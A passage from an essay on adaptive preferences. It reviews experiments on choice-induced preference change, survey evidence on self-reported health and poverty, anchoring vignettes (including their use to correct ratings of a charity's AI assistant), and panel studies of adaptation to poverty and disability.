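Before the first choice, green beats blue in three of the six orders. Once the monkey has chosen red over blue, only the orders in the first three rows remain possible, and green beats blue in two of them. So if all six orders were equally likely to begin with, a monkey that rejected blue should prefer green to blue two-thirds of the time, even if its preferences never change.

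Chen and Risen apply this to the children's results in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. After rejecting a sticker, children chose it over the third one only 37% of the time. Children who had received a sticker without choosing it picked the equivalent sticker 53% of the time. The right comparison for the 37% is about 33%, not the 50% that Egan and colleagues expected. If each choice matched the child's real preference 90% of the time, the expected figure would rise to about 39%, so the children's behaviour is close to what fixed preferences would produce.

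The same thing can happen with ratings. Suppose a worker's real opinion of one poster is 8 out of 10 and of another is 6, but she first rates both 7. If she then has to choose between them, she will probably take the one she really likes more. If she does, and her second ratings match her real opinions, the chosen poster rises by one point and the rejected poster falls by one. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated this experiment 10,000 times with people whose preferences never changed. The simulated people still appeared to like what they had chosen more than before and what they had rejected less. This apparent change was also larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, which is what dissonance theory predicts for a real effect.

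Chen and Risen checked for the illusion with 80 people and 15 art prints. Everyone ranked the prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice after the first ranking, and the other half made it after the second. The second group's choice came too late to affect either ranking, but the print they later chose still tended to rise from the first ranking to the second. Chen and Risen found no reliable extra change in the group that chose earlier. In a second experiment, which made the choice matter more, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

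Chen and Risen also tried to prove that the traditional experiment will always show this false change if ratings are imprecise and choices partly follow preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a mistake in the proof in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. They describe people who meet all of Chen and Risen's conditions but whose fixed preferences produce no false change, or even a change in the opposite direction. The proof holds when the two options start with exactly equal ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the traditional experiment is flawed, but they think decades of results in the same direction are still some evidence of a real effect.

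A similar illusion could mislead someone studying deprivation. Suppose a researcher finds that people in Ana's suburb, where few can afford the train, care less about trains than people elsewhere with similar incomes. They may have adapted, or the suburb may have attracted people who never cared much about trains, since anyone who loved them would have had a reason to live somewhere else. Asking everyone about trains before they moved would help only partly. If their answers were imprecise, their choice of where to live would be further evidence of their real preferences, just as the monkey's first choice was.

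### What the corrected experiments found

One way to remove the illusion is to make sure the choice does not depend on what people like. In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010) had children choose between toys they could not see, and gave monkeys the impression of choosing when the experimenters had really decided. The subjects still showed signs of turning against what they had apparently rejected. Izuma and Murayama were not convinced, partly because the children's later choice, meant to reveal their new preference, was also blind.

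In Sharot (2010), adults believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but showed no such change when a computer made the choice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), people picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers then led some of them to believe they had picked the other one. These people later found the face they had originally rejected more attractive.

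Not every study that applied a correction found an effect. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (Holden, 2009) found no change after people chose between things they liked unequally, and possibly weak evidence of change after they chose between things they liked equally.

Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and estimated an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of traditional experiments. A larger review, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), covered 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and estimated the effect at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. Some doubt remains about the corrections, since *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) argues that further problems affect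 even Chen and Risen's improved design. Still, the balance of evidence favours a real effect that is smaller than psychologists used to think.

The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023) tested gambles for real money and published their plan in advance. They first offered each person a target gamble alongside one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so that people took or rejected the target for reasons unrelated to taste. Everyone then chose between the target gambles and new ones. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had taken the targets earlier chose them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. They had planned the study around an effect of 0.2, half the average that Enisman and colleagues found. But obvious choices should cause little dissonance,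 and the study did not test choices that involve a real sacrifice.

These experiments are useful here mainly for their method. They show that a preference can shift slightly after a choice, usually within a single session, which is very different from adapting to years of deprivation. The researchers could detect even this small shift only by controlling who chose what, or by finding out what a comparison group would have chosen. Most recommender system records are more like the traditional experiment, because people's existing tastes influence what they click on.

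### Adaptation as a bias towards the present

Some economists have shown how choices can reveal adaptation if we assume more about people. The most ambitious attempt is von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013). He calls preferences adaptive when people value their present situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were living in a different one. More exactly, for any two situations x and y, if a person accustomed to x prefers y, they would still prefer y once accustomed to it. In his example, a person living in Berlin who would rather live in Paris still prefers Paris after moving there.

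This definition is wider than Elster's and does not imply a fault. It allows bus users to prefer the bus while train users prefer the train. It excludes people who always want what they don't have, as when bus users prefer the train and train users prefer the bus. Fixed preferences also satisfy it, as the special case in which getting used to something doesn't change what people prefer.

The definition implies that, at the same prices and with the same income, a person should buy more of something if they consumed more of it in the past. If Ana and her neighbour have the same income and pay the same fares, but the neighbour's old job came with a rail pass, the neighbour should now buy more train tickets than Ana. Von Weizsäcker notes that studies of consumer spending have often found this pattern, which economists call habit formation.

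The pattern has other possible causes. The neighbour may have learned which trains are reliable, or may find working out a new route a nuisance. She may also have taken the job because she always liked trains, which is Chen's problem again. The prediction is therefore better for ruling out adaptation than for proving it, unless something unrelated to taste decided who got the pass, as in a field experiment.

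Von Weizsäcker also proposes a way to judge whether a change makes people better off, even though their preferences change with it. Suppose Ana prefers the bus or the train, whichever she is used to. Her preferences before and after a switch can't show which is better, so he looks for a series of small steps, each of which she welcomes at the time. She might be glad to swap one bus trip a week for a train trip, glad to swap another some months later, and eventually take the train every day. If such a series leads from the bus to the train and none leads back, he counts the train as better.

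This works only if such steps never go round in a circle, and his definition alone does not guarantee that. Adapting his counterexample to Ana's commute, suppose that her ranking depends on what she is used to:

| What Ana is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Bus | Train, bus, bicycle |
| Train | Bicycle, train, bus |
| Bicycle | Bus, bicycle, train |

These preferences are adaptive by his definition. But she would gladly switch from the bus to the train, then to the bicycle, then back to the bus.

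To exclude circles, von Weizsäcker further assumes that preferences vary smoothly and that people always prefer having more of everything. His third assumption concerns indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that a person likes equally. If two curves from different preferences pass through the same combination, they must either coincide or meet only there. He also assumes that people would choose a series of improvements over staying put, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. He acknowledges that this last assumption is where he introduces a comparison between different preferences, so it is normative in much the same sense as Armstrong and Mindermann's.

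Under the second of the three assumptions, someone like Lena can become fonder of the goods she is used to and less fond of the goods she has gone without, but she cannot become content with less of everything, the case that worried Sen. Von Weizsäcker also considers only the effects of a person's own past consumption, leaving out the influence of employers, husbands and neighbours.

### Adaptation that people see coming

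A more recent model, from Ozbek's *Adaptive risk assessments* (2023), treats adaptation as deliberate and effortful. A person chooses a lottery knowing that, before she learns the result, she can make an effort to change how she values the possible prizes. Nobody can see this effort, which may be purely mental, but Ozbek proves that her choices between lotteries can reveal how burdensome it is.

In a simplified example, the best prize is £100, worth 1 to her, and the worst is nothing, worth 0. Without any effort, £40 is worth 0.4. She can make herself appreciate it more, so that it is worth 0.6, but the effort takes away 0.1. If she is certain to get the £40, she makes the effort, because 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 is more than 0.4. If she has only a one-in-four chance of getting it, she doesn't, because the effort would leave her with 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 without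 it.

We could find this out by asking what chance of winning £100 she would accept in exchange for a given chance of winning £40. She would swap a certain £40 for a 50% chance of £100. If her valuations were fixed, she would then swap a 25% chance of £40 for a 12.5% chance of £100, but she would accept 10%. By repeating the question for other chances of winning £40, we would find that the effort becomes worthwhile at a 50% chance. At that point the expected gain is half of the extra 0.2 of value, so the effort itself must reduce value by 0.1.

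The method assumes that she foresees both the effort and its benefit when she chooses. This would fit a Stoic who sets out to want less, and perhaps Enoch's teenager if she decided to learn to love philosophy. The fox doesn't know that he is adapting, so the method would not fit him, or Lena if her wants faded over years without her noticing. It also requires choices made before the person adapts, but a charity usually meets people long afterwards. Ozbek studies attitudes to risk and does not apply the model to deprivation.

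### When choices are poor evidence

A more modest approach is to ask when we should distrust choices. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain what people do from those that represent their actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: people choose passively, the choice is complicated, they have little personal experience of it, somebody is marketing an option to them, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

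Lena's decision could meet all five. She has never filed a claim, the procedure is confusing, and not claiming requires no action. Her employer may be telling everyone that the pay is fair, and the money would arrive months after the trouble of asking for it. Her choices would then be poor evidence of her interests even if she had not adapted. The list can therefore help us decide when we need other evidence, but it can't show that adaptation is the cause.

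Beshears and colleagues also discuss six ways to learn about people's interests from their behaviour and statements, using examples from saving and investment. Each depends on an assumption that adaptation might violate:

| Approach | What it would have to assume in Lena's case |
|---|---|
| Fit a model of both her interests and her mistakes | The model describes her mistakes correctly |
| Require her to make an active decision | She still has the preference that her inaction was hiding |
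| Look at what people choose after long experience | Experience brings choices closer to interests |
| Average the choices of many people | Their mistakes differ and cancel out |
| Ask her what she prefers | Her answer has not adapted along with her choices |
| Look at what well-informed people choose | She differs from them mainly in what she knows |

The third assumption is sensible for an investor, since someone who has managed a pension for thirty years has had time to notice mistakes, but it may be backwards for Lena. If low pay has changed what she wants, it has affected her most recent choices the most, and what she wanted in her first month at work may be a better guide. Averaging also fails if everyone at her workplace has adapted in the same direction. To decide which choices to trust, we would need payroll records showing how long her employer had underpaid her and her colleagues.

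## Can satisfaction be checked against living conditions?

The oldest external check compares what people say about their lives with an independent measure of how they live. If people are more content than their conditions would lead us to expect, the researcher attributes the excess to adaptation. Suppose a transport agency finds that most riders give two stars to a 75-minute trip on a bus that is often late. Ana gives it five, so the agency might conclude that her other three stars come from lowered expectations. But they could also come from a friendly driver, or from anything else the agency didn't measure. (Many disabled people report good lives that outsiders find hard to explain, and the outsiders may be the ones who are wrong.)

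### Who reports being ill

Sen's best-known example comes from a health survey done in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. By Sen's account, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. None of the widows called her health "indifferent", although that description is vaguer and depends more on a person's own judgement. Sen did not believe the widows were healthier, because widows in rural Bengal generally had less food and medical care than men. He thought they had come to accept their condition as normal.

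The widows may have been younger than the widowers, since women usually married older men and seldom remarried. Age is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but Sen's reading still depends on what he knew about widows in general.

Sen (2002), in *Health*, made a similar argument about whole populations. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest lives of any Indian state, with a life expectancy of about 74 years at the time, but it had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with short lives and poor medical care, had one of the lowest. People in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease. Anyone who trusted these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three and the United States the sickest. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) found the same pattern within India in surveys over the years, with reported illness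 well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar.

Adaptation is only one possible cause. People in Kerala live long enough to develop chronic diseases, and they see doctors who tell them what they have. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with medical tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so someone who has never had it measured has nothing to adapt to. They lack information, like a version of Ana who has never heard of the train.

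*Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) came closer to isolating perception by using a 1995–96 survey that asked older people to rate their health and also recorded disabilities and other objective signs of illness. The region where a woman lived generally affected how she perceived her health. This suggests that standards differ between parts of India, though it doesn't show that deprivation lowered them.

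*Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading* tested whether poorer Indians report less illness than richer ones, as we might expect if deprivation generally kept people from noticing illness. It found that people with no education reported more illness than the most educated. Sen could reply that the least educated may be so much sicker that they report more illness even while overlooking some of it. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that poor people's complaints are generally uninformative.

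Self-reports can also contain information that outsiders miss. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review which found that, in the great majority of cases, people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. Sen himself thought that a good doctor would want to know both what patients perceive and what an examination shows.

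### Getting used to a low income

Poverty researchers have a similar problem with a question they designed to respect people's preferences. European surveys ask whether a household has things like a car, a washing machine and a week's holiday away from home. If something is missing, they ask whether the household can't afford it or doesn't want it, and count only what it can't afford. This avoids classifying people as deprived because they dislike cars. But people who stopped wanting a car because they couldn't afford one would also say they don't want it, so the survey wouldn't count it.

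*Subjective Well being and the Measurement of Poverty* (Kelly, 2014) lists several researchers who have criticised the question on these grounds. One is the sociologist Björn Halleröd, whose 2006 analysis of Swedish data found that adaptive preferences still affected the answers.

Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, tested this with about 1,300 people from a Swiss survey that interviews the same households every year. They counted how many years between 2006 and 2010 each person had been poor, meaning that their household's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60% of the national median. About 77% had never been poor, and 1.8% had been poor in all five years. They then compared the 2010 answers of people with the same income that year, taking account of education, employment, age, sex and household composition, so any remaining difference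 should reflect how long people had been poor.

| Answer in 2010 | Each extra year in poverty | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being unable to afford three or more items, among people lacking equally many | 13% lower | About 50% lower |
| Odds of lacking more items, for any reason | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Income they say they need to make ends meet | 5% lower | 24% lower |
| Odds of being more satisfied with household income | 9% higher | 56% higher |
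| Odds of being more satisfied with life in general | No change | No change |

If half of newly poor people who lacked a given number of items said they couldn't afford at least three of them, about a third of similar people who had been poor for five years would say so. The two groups went without about as much, but those who had been poor longer were more likely to describe this as a choice.

Adaptation would look like this, but there are other explanations. Someone who has just become poor may still have the rent and loan payments of a better-paid life, and so really need more money. Someone who has been poor for years may have learned where to shop cheaply. People who never wanted much may also be more willing to stay in badly paid work, just as people who don't care about trains may be more willing to live in Ana's suburb. Researchers would need to know what each person wanted before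 becoming poor.

Life satisfaction did not rise with years in poverty. Crettaz and Suter think this is because life satisfaction depends on much besides money, such as health. People may therefore get used to a low income without becoming more satisfied with their lives.

One measure of deprivation rose slightly with each year in poverty instead of falling. It weighted each item people couldn't afford by the share of the Swiss public who considered it necessary. When the researchers counted the same items without weights, measured deprivation fell. They suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that nearly everyone considers necessary. If so, adaptation should distort answers about a washing machine less than answers about a dishwasher. Another solution is to count everything a household lacks, whatever the reason. Adaptation then has little effect, but people who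 dislike cars count as deprived again.

### Measuring the standard itself

Good data on living conditions are often unavailable, and some things, such as pain or political influence, have no simple measure. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed measuring people's standards directly. Their method uses anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate their own situation, then the imaginary people's situations on the same scale. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in how people rate them should reveal differences in their standards.

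Ana's change of standard raised her scores out of 10 for the bus and the train by the same amount. Suppose, for example, that she also rates the commutes of two imaginary people. Maria spends two hours on a bus that is late most days, and Tom spends 45 minutes on one that is rarely late.

| Trip | Score in first year | Score today |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's bus | 3 | 7 |
| The train | 6 | 10 |
| Maria's bus | 1 | 5 |
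| Tom's bus | 5 | 9 |

The researcher replaces each of Ana's scores for her own trip with its position relative to Maria's and Tom's:

- 1 if it is below Maria's
- 2 if it equals Maria's
- 3 if it is between the two
- 4 if it equals Tom's
- 5 if it is above Tom's

Ana's bus gets a 3 and the train gets a 5 in both years. The corrected scores can therefore be compared across years, and they show that the bus has not improved. More vignettes make the scale finer, since J vignettes give 2J + 1 positions.

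If people can use any number on the scale, a simple formula gives a more exact result:

corrected score = (own − lower vignette)/(higher vignette − lower vignette)

For the bus, the formula gives (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 in the first year and (7 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.5 today. It also works if Ana has become less sensitive to differences. If she now scored Maria's trip 7, Tom's 8 and her own 7.5, the result would still be 0.5.

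King and colleagues tried the method in 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. They asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then answered the same question about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and is likely to win. Moses, who has the least, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

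The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. The correction reversed the order. It also showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents thought they had less say than Moses. They had rated themselves fairly high because they had a lower standard for what counted as having some say.

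Political influence has no independent measure, so the researchers could check this result only against what they knew about the two countries. They could test the method better on eyesight, because surveys in China and Slovakia asked people how much difficulty they had recognising someone across the road and also tested some of them with a standard eye chart. The Chinese respondents did clearly worse on the chart. People's answers about their own eyesight, analysed in the usual way, showed no significant difference between the countries, but once corrected with vignettes, they differed in the same direction as the chart results.

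These results show that standards differ and that vignettes can help correct for this, but not why the standards differ. Years without a vote or without glasses might have lowered people's expectations. The difference might also come from a habit of giving positive answers, or from a translation that made one of the options sound milder.

### What people accept as good care

Patients in poor countries often report high satisfaction with bad health care, so researchers have used vignettes to check whether patients' standards are low. *Expectations of healthcare quality* (Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 17,996 internet users in twelve low- and middle-income countries. Everyone read about a man who visits a clinic for his high blood pressure. The nurse is polite and changes his medicine, but doesn't measure his blood pressure or ask about his symptoms. More than half of respondents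 (53%) rated this care as good, very good or excellent. Versions with a rude nurse or an injured arm got similar ratings.

Some differences between respondents fit the idea of adaptation. The odds of a good rating were more than twice as high for people with no schooling as for university graduates. The odds were also 47% higher for people who said health workers had discriminated against them or made them feel inferior. Roder-DeWan and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle, in which bad care lowers expectations and low expectations reduce the pressure to improve care.

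But the largest difference was by self-rated health: people who called their health excellent had about five times the odds of giving a good rating as those who called it poor. Healthy people may not have thought much about what a clinic should do, or some people may choose the positive end of any scale. A description of good care could have helped separate these possibilities, because someone with low expectations should still rate it above the bad visit, while someone who ticks "good" for everything would rate both the same. The researchers left it out to keep the survey short.

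*Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026), a later study, included one. It surveyed 18,312 people who had used health care in the past year, in countries ranging from Ethiopia to the United States. Only 16.1% rated a description of poor care as fair or better, and fewer than 8% rated it as good or better, a rating that 53% had given in the earlier study. Seven countries were in both studies, so the choice of countries can't fully explain the difference.

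Lewis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to their different vignettes, nationally representative samples, and inclusion of people with less education and income. The last explanation is puzzling, because in their own data these people were more likely to accept poor care. The wording of the vignettes therefore probably explains much of the difference. This is a serious weakness for estimating how common low standards are, but it matters less for comparing groups who read the same text.

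The differences between groups gave mixed support for the idea of adaptation. People who had waited at least an hour at their last visit had 25% higher odds of accepting poor care, but there was no clear difference for people who had experienced discrimination. Acceptance was highest in South Korea, a rich country, where 41% rated the poor care as fair or better, compared with 6% in the United Kingdom. The researchers suggest that South Koreans may be used to short visits that end with a prescription, and may like them.

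### When the assumptions fail

Vignettes correct people's answers only if two assumptions hold. The first, response consistency, is that people rate themselves and the imaginary people by the same standard. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a description as showing the same level of whatever the researcher is measuring, apart from random error.

Deprivation could easily undermine response consistency. In Enoch's example, a woman eats too little so that her husband can have more. She may think that a small meal is enough for a wife but not for a husband. If the vignettes described hungry men, she would rate their meals as inadequate, and the correction would not account for her lower standard for herself. King and colleagues recommend giving the imaginary people names that match the respondent's sex and culture, which would help. Researchers could also describe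 the same meal to everyone but randomly vary whether a man or a woman eats it. A difference in the ratings would reveal a double standard, but as Baber might point out, the woman could be reporting the local code of conduct without accepting it.

Vignette equivalence can fail in ways researchers don't anticipate. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa who tried out the question thought that anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

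Early tests of equivalence mostly checked whether people put the vignettes in the expected order. These tests are weak because two groups can agree on the order and still disagree about how bad each case is. In 2011, the economist Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues devised a stricter test. If everyone understands two vignettes in the same way, the distance between them should be the same for every group after adjusting for how each group uses the scale. They applied this test to vignettes about mobility and memory from an English survey of older people and found strong evidence against equivalence.

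*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) tested some of the world's most widely used health vignettes, using answers from 52,388 people in ten countries and 4,528 people in a separate American survey. The evidence on response consistency was encouraging, but equivalence failed substantially, both between countries and between richer and poorer groups. The researchers concluded that these vignettes did not make people's answers comparable. The differences between richer and poorer groups matter most here, because a study of adaptation would usually compare people who have been deprived with people who haven't.

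Defenders of the method reply that a correction can be useful without being perfect. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, says the corrected answer only needs to be closer to the truth than the original. Suppose Ana's lower standard adds 4 points to her score for her own trip but only 3 points to her scores for Maria's and Tom's. Subtracting 3 leaves an error of 1 instead of 4. In general, if her standard adds s points to her own score and v points to her scores for the vignettes, the correction reduces the error whenever v is between 0 and 2s. It increases the error if, for example, she has become more lenient about her own trip but stricter about other people's.

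This is a good reply to doubts about response consistency, because the same person gives both ratings and is likely to have similar biases in each. It is less convincing about equivalence, because if rich and poor people picture different things when they read about Maria, the resulting error could be large and might not offset the original one.

The other reply is that researchers can write better vignettes. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues mention a study of Irish students whose vignettes gave the number of drinks a person had in a night, which leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "drinks heavily". *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) presents statistical tools for choosing vignettes. The method may therefore still work even though particular vignettes have failed, but researchers need to test new vignettes before using them.

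### Why a change in ranking escapes

Even perfect vignettes would correct only for a change in standards. Ana's ratings of Maria's and Tom's bus trips show how strict she is about buses, but not whether she still wants the train. Her bus would get a corrected score of 3 whether she longed for the train or had stopped thinking about it.

Adding a third commuter, Petra, who takes the 25-minute train, would not solve the problem. The researcher would expect everyone to rate Petra's trip highest, but if Ana has come to dislike trains, she will rate it below Tom's. The method assumes that everyone ranks the vignettes in the same order, apart from random error, so the simple version treats vignettes as tied when someone puts them in an unexpected order. Treating Petra's and Tom's trips as tied would discard the only sign that Ana's ranking had changed.

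A researcher could look at these reversals instead of discarding them. King and colleagues advise checking whether unexpected orders are more common in some groups than in others, because a difference may mean that the question measures more than one thing. If people who can't afford the train put Petra below Tom much more often than people who can, that would suggest that some of them had adapted. But people who dislike trains may instead have chosen to live where trains are expensive.

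### Applying vignettes to ratings of an AI system

The charity could use vignettes to interpret the star ratings that workers give its assistant. It would write three short sample answers to a question about unpaid wages. Answer A tells the worker to contact a lawyer, B names the right claim form, and C goes through the form line by line and gives the deadline. All three concern the same task, so most workers should agree that C is the clearest.

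Suppose two workers rate the answers they received and then the samples, each out of five stars:

| | Own answer | A | B | C | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with a low standard | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 (equal to B) |
| Worker with a high standard | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 (between B and C) |

The first worker's answer looks better when judged by stars, but the second worker's looks better when judged by corrected scores. The charity could train its assistant on the corrected scores without knowing anyone's income, and answers would no longer get extra credit for going to people who are easy to please.

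The charity could also use the samples to look for adaptation. If workers whose employers had underpaid them for years gave A three stars, and similar workers on full pay gave it one, that would be evidence that low standards are associated with deprivation. But the underpaid workers might have low standards because they had never seen a good answer, which the charity could check by asking them to rate A again some time after reading C.

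Thumbs-ups contain much less information. A worker who approves of her own answer and all three samples shows only that her standard is below A. The charity would learn that her approval means little, but not whether her own answer was closer to A or to C. To learn that, it would need to use a scale with more steps or ask her which sample her answer most resembled. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises against asking for that comparison, because respondents had trouble keeping all the descriptions in mind at once.

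The same guide recommends asking people to rate themselves first and showing the vignettes later, in random order, so that they don't influence the first rating. To save time, a survey can show vignettes to a random subset of people and use characteristics such as age and education to estimate everyone else's standards. This would be risky for an AI system, whose operator may know little about its users. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, which used data from Qatar, points out that research has focused on differences between groups and understated differences between individuals within a population. The charity would do better to show every regular user a few vignettes, perhaps one a week.

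The charity would not need vignettes for pairwise choices, because a standard that shifts every score equally doesn't change which option scores higher. Vignettes also would not help with a worker who has stopped wanting her unpaid wages and prefers budgeting tips to any guide to claiming them. The charity could add budgeting tips to its samples and place them below C, but she would then seem to be putting the samples in the wrong order. To call that a mistake, the charity would have to assume that she is better off claiming the money, which she disputes.

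## Can change over time or new options reveal adaptation?

A one-time survey, with or without vignettes, can't show what people wanted before. Researchers looking for preference changes can follow the same people for years as their circumstances get better or worse. They can also find places where people gained or lost an option and check whether their preferences changed too.

### When incomes rise and fall

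The British Household Panel Survey interviewed the same people every year and asked how satisfied they were with their finances. Suppose three respondents now live on £20,000 a year. One has had about that much for a decade, one used to have £30,000, and one used to have £12,000. If people adapt fully to what they have, all three should be equally satisfied. If they still judge by their old income, the one who had £30,000 should be the least satisfied and the one who had £12,000 the most.

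Answers collected over ten years fit neither prediction. Among people with the same current income, those whose income had fallen over a longer period were less satisfied than those whose income had stayed constant. Those whose income had risen were no more satisfied than the constant-income group. The comparison allowed for changes in family size and disability, and for ethnicity and employment. People seem to adapt to higher income much more easily than to lower income.

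Sen worried that people get used to having less, so this finding fits poorly with the claim that the poor grow content. It also counts against the idea that poverty leaves people permanently easy to please, since the person whose income rose from £12,000 should then be unusually happy with £20,000. But the person whose income fell from £30,000 may still have a mortgage based on that income, so their dissatisfaction would reflect a real shortage of money as well as the standard they were used to. In the short-term results, people whose income had risen in the past year were less satisfied than people with a steady income, which no simple account of adaptation predicts.

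The British results do support Sen's narrower point about comparing people. Someone who has always had a low income reports more satisfaction with it than someone whose income has just fallen to the same level. If a government sent help to whoever was least satisfied, the newly poor would get more than the long-term poor, though both have the same income and neither group is necessarily content.

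*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) compared people's satisfaction with life during a spell of poverty with their own satisfaction before it. The data came from a German survey of almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012, who rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 each year. The study used the same 60% poverty line as Crettaz and Suter's Swiss study and found 8,115 cases in which someone became poor for the first time during the survey.

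| Time since becoming poor | Change in life satisfaction, everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 1–2 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| 2–3 years | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 3–4 years | −0.25 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| 4–5 years | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Over 5 years | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.13 |

If people adapted to poverty, their losses in satisfaction would shrink towards zero the longer they stayed poor. The losses stay about the same, except among women who had been poor for more than five years. Most of those women had become poor after age 60, and Clark and colleagues suspect that some were recovering from being widowed. Fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,600 spells of poverty among women lasted more than five years.

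Clark and colleagues checked two things that might have hidden adaptation. People's poverty could have deepened as they got used to it, but the results were the same after controlling for how far below the poverty line they were. The people who adapted best might also have left poverty soonest, leaving the unhappiest behind, but the losses were just as steady when the analysis included only long spells of poverty.

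Di Tella and colleagues had earlier analyzed the same German survey and found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. Clark and colleagues point out that few of those changes would have been falls into poverty. Like the British results, this suggests that findings about income in general are weak evidence about people who lose most of what they had.

The German results also cast doubt on Crettaz and Suter's finding that people who had been poor for longer were more satisfied with their household income. In Germany, this satisfaction seemed, if anything, to fall the longer people stayed poor. The Swiss study compared different people in the same year, while the German one compared people with their own past. Both results could hold if people who were always easy to satisfy are more likely to stay poor, a selection problem that the Swiss data couldn't rule out.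 The countries and the questions also differ, so this explanation isn't certain.

The study's sample limits what it can tell us about Sen's contented poor. To see people become poor, the researchers had to leave out everyone who was already poor when they joined the survey. That would have excluded someone like Jayamma, who began carrying bricks decades before anybody would have interviewed her. The results were similar whatever the education of a person's father, which is a rough sign of whether the person grew up poor. But growing up poor and then doing better for a time is different from always having been poor.

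People may also be adapting somewhat even when their loss of satisfaction stays constant. Life can get harder in ways that income doesn't capture, as savings run out, shoes wear out and friends stop inviting people who never pay their share. A person's standard could fall at the same rate, leaving the satisfaction score unchanged. Someone can also stop wanting a particular thing, as Ana may have stopped wanting the train, while staying just as unhappy with life in general.

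*Poverty and Well-Being* (2013), which used German data on 42,500 people, found that people who had been poor were less satisfied with life even after they escaped poverty. A lasting drop in their standards should have made them more satisfied, but poverty may also have done lasting damage, for instance to their health, that outweighs the effect of any such drop. An experimenter who compares formerly poor people with others on the same income therefore shouldn't assume that the formerly poor will give higher ratings.

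### When people become disabled

Income is hard to study because people partly choose it. In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) list what a sound test of adaptation needs: information from before the event, an event that people largely didn't bring about, a comparison group, a representative sample, and enough other data to adjust for factors like income. They thought disability came closer to meeting them than most events, and used the British survey to study it.

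People counted as disabled if they were too ill or disabled to work. Their disability counted as severe if they also couldn't manage at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs, dressing or walking for ten minutes. The survey had at least five consecutive years of answers from 61 people who became disabled. Their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 4.8 in the two years before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year they became disabled, and 4.1 two years later.

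To estimate the recovery more precisely, Oswald and Powdthavee fitted an equation to the whole sample:

life satisfaction = α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P) + other factors

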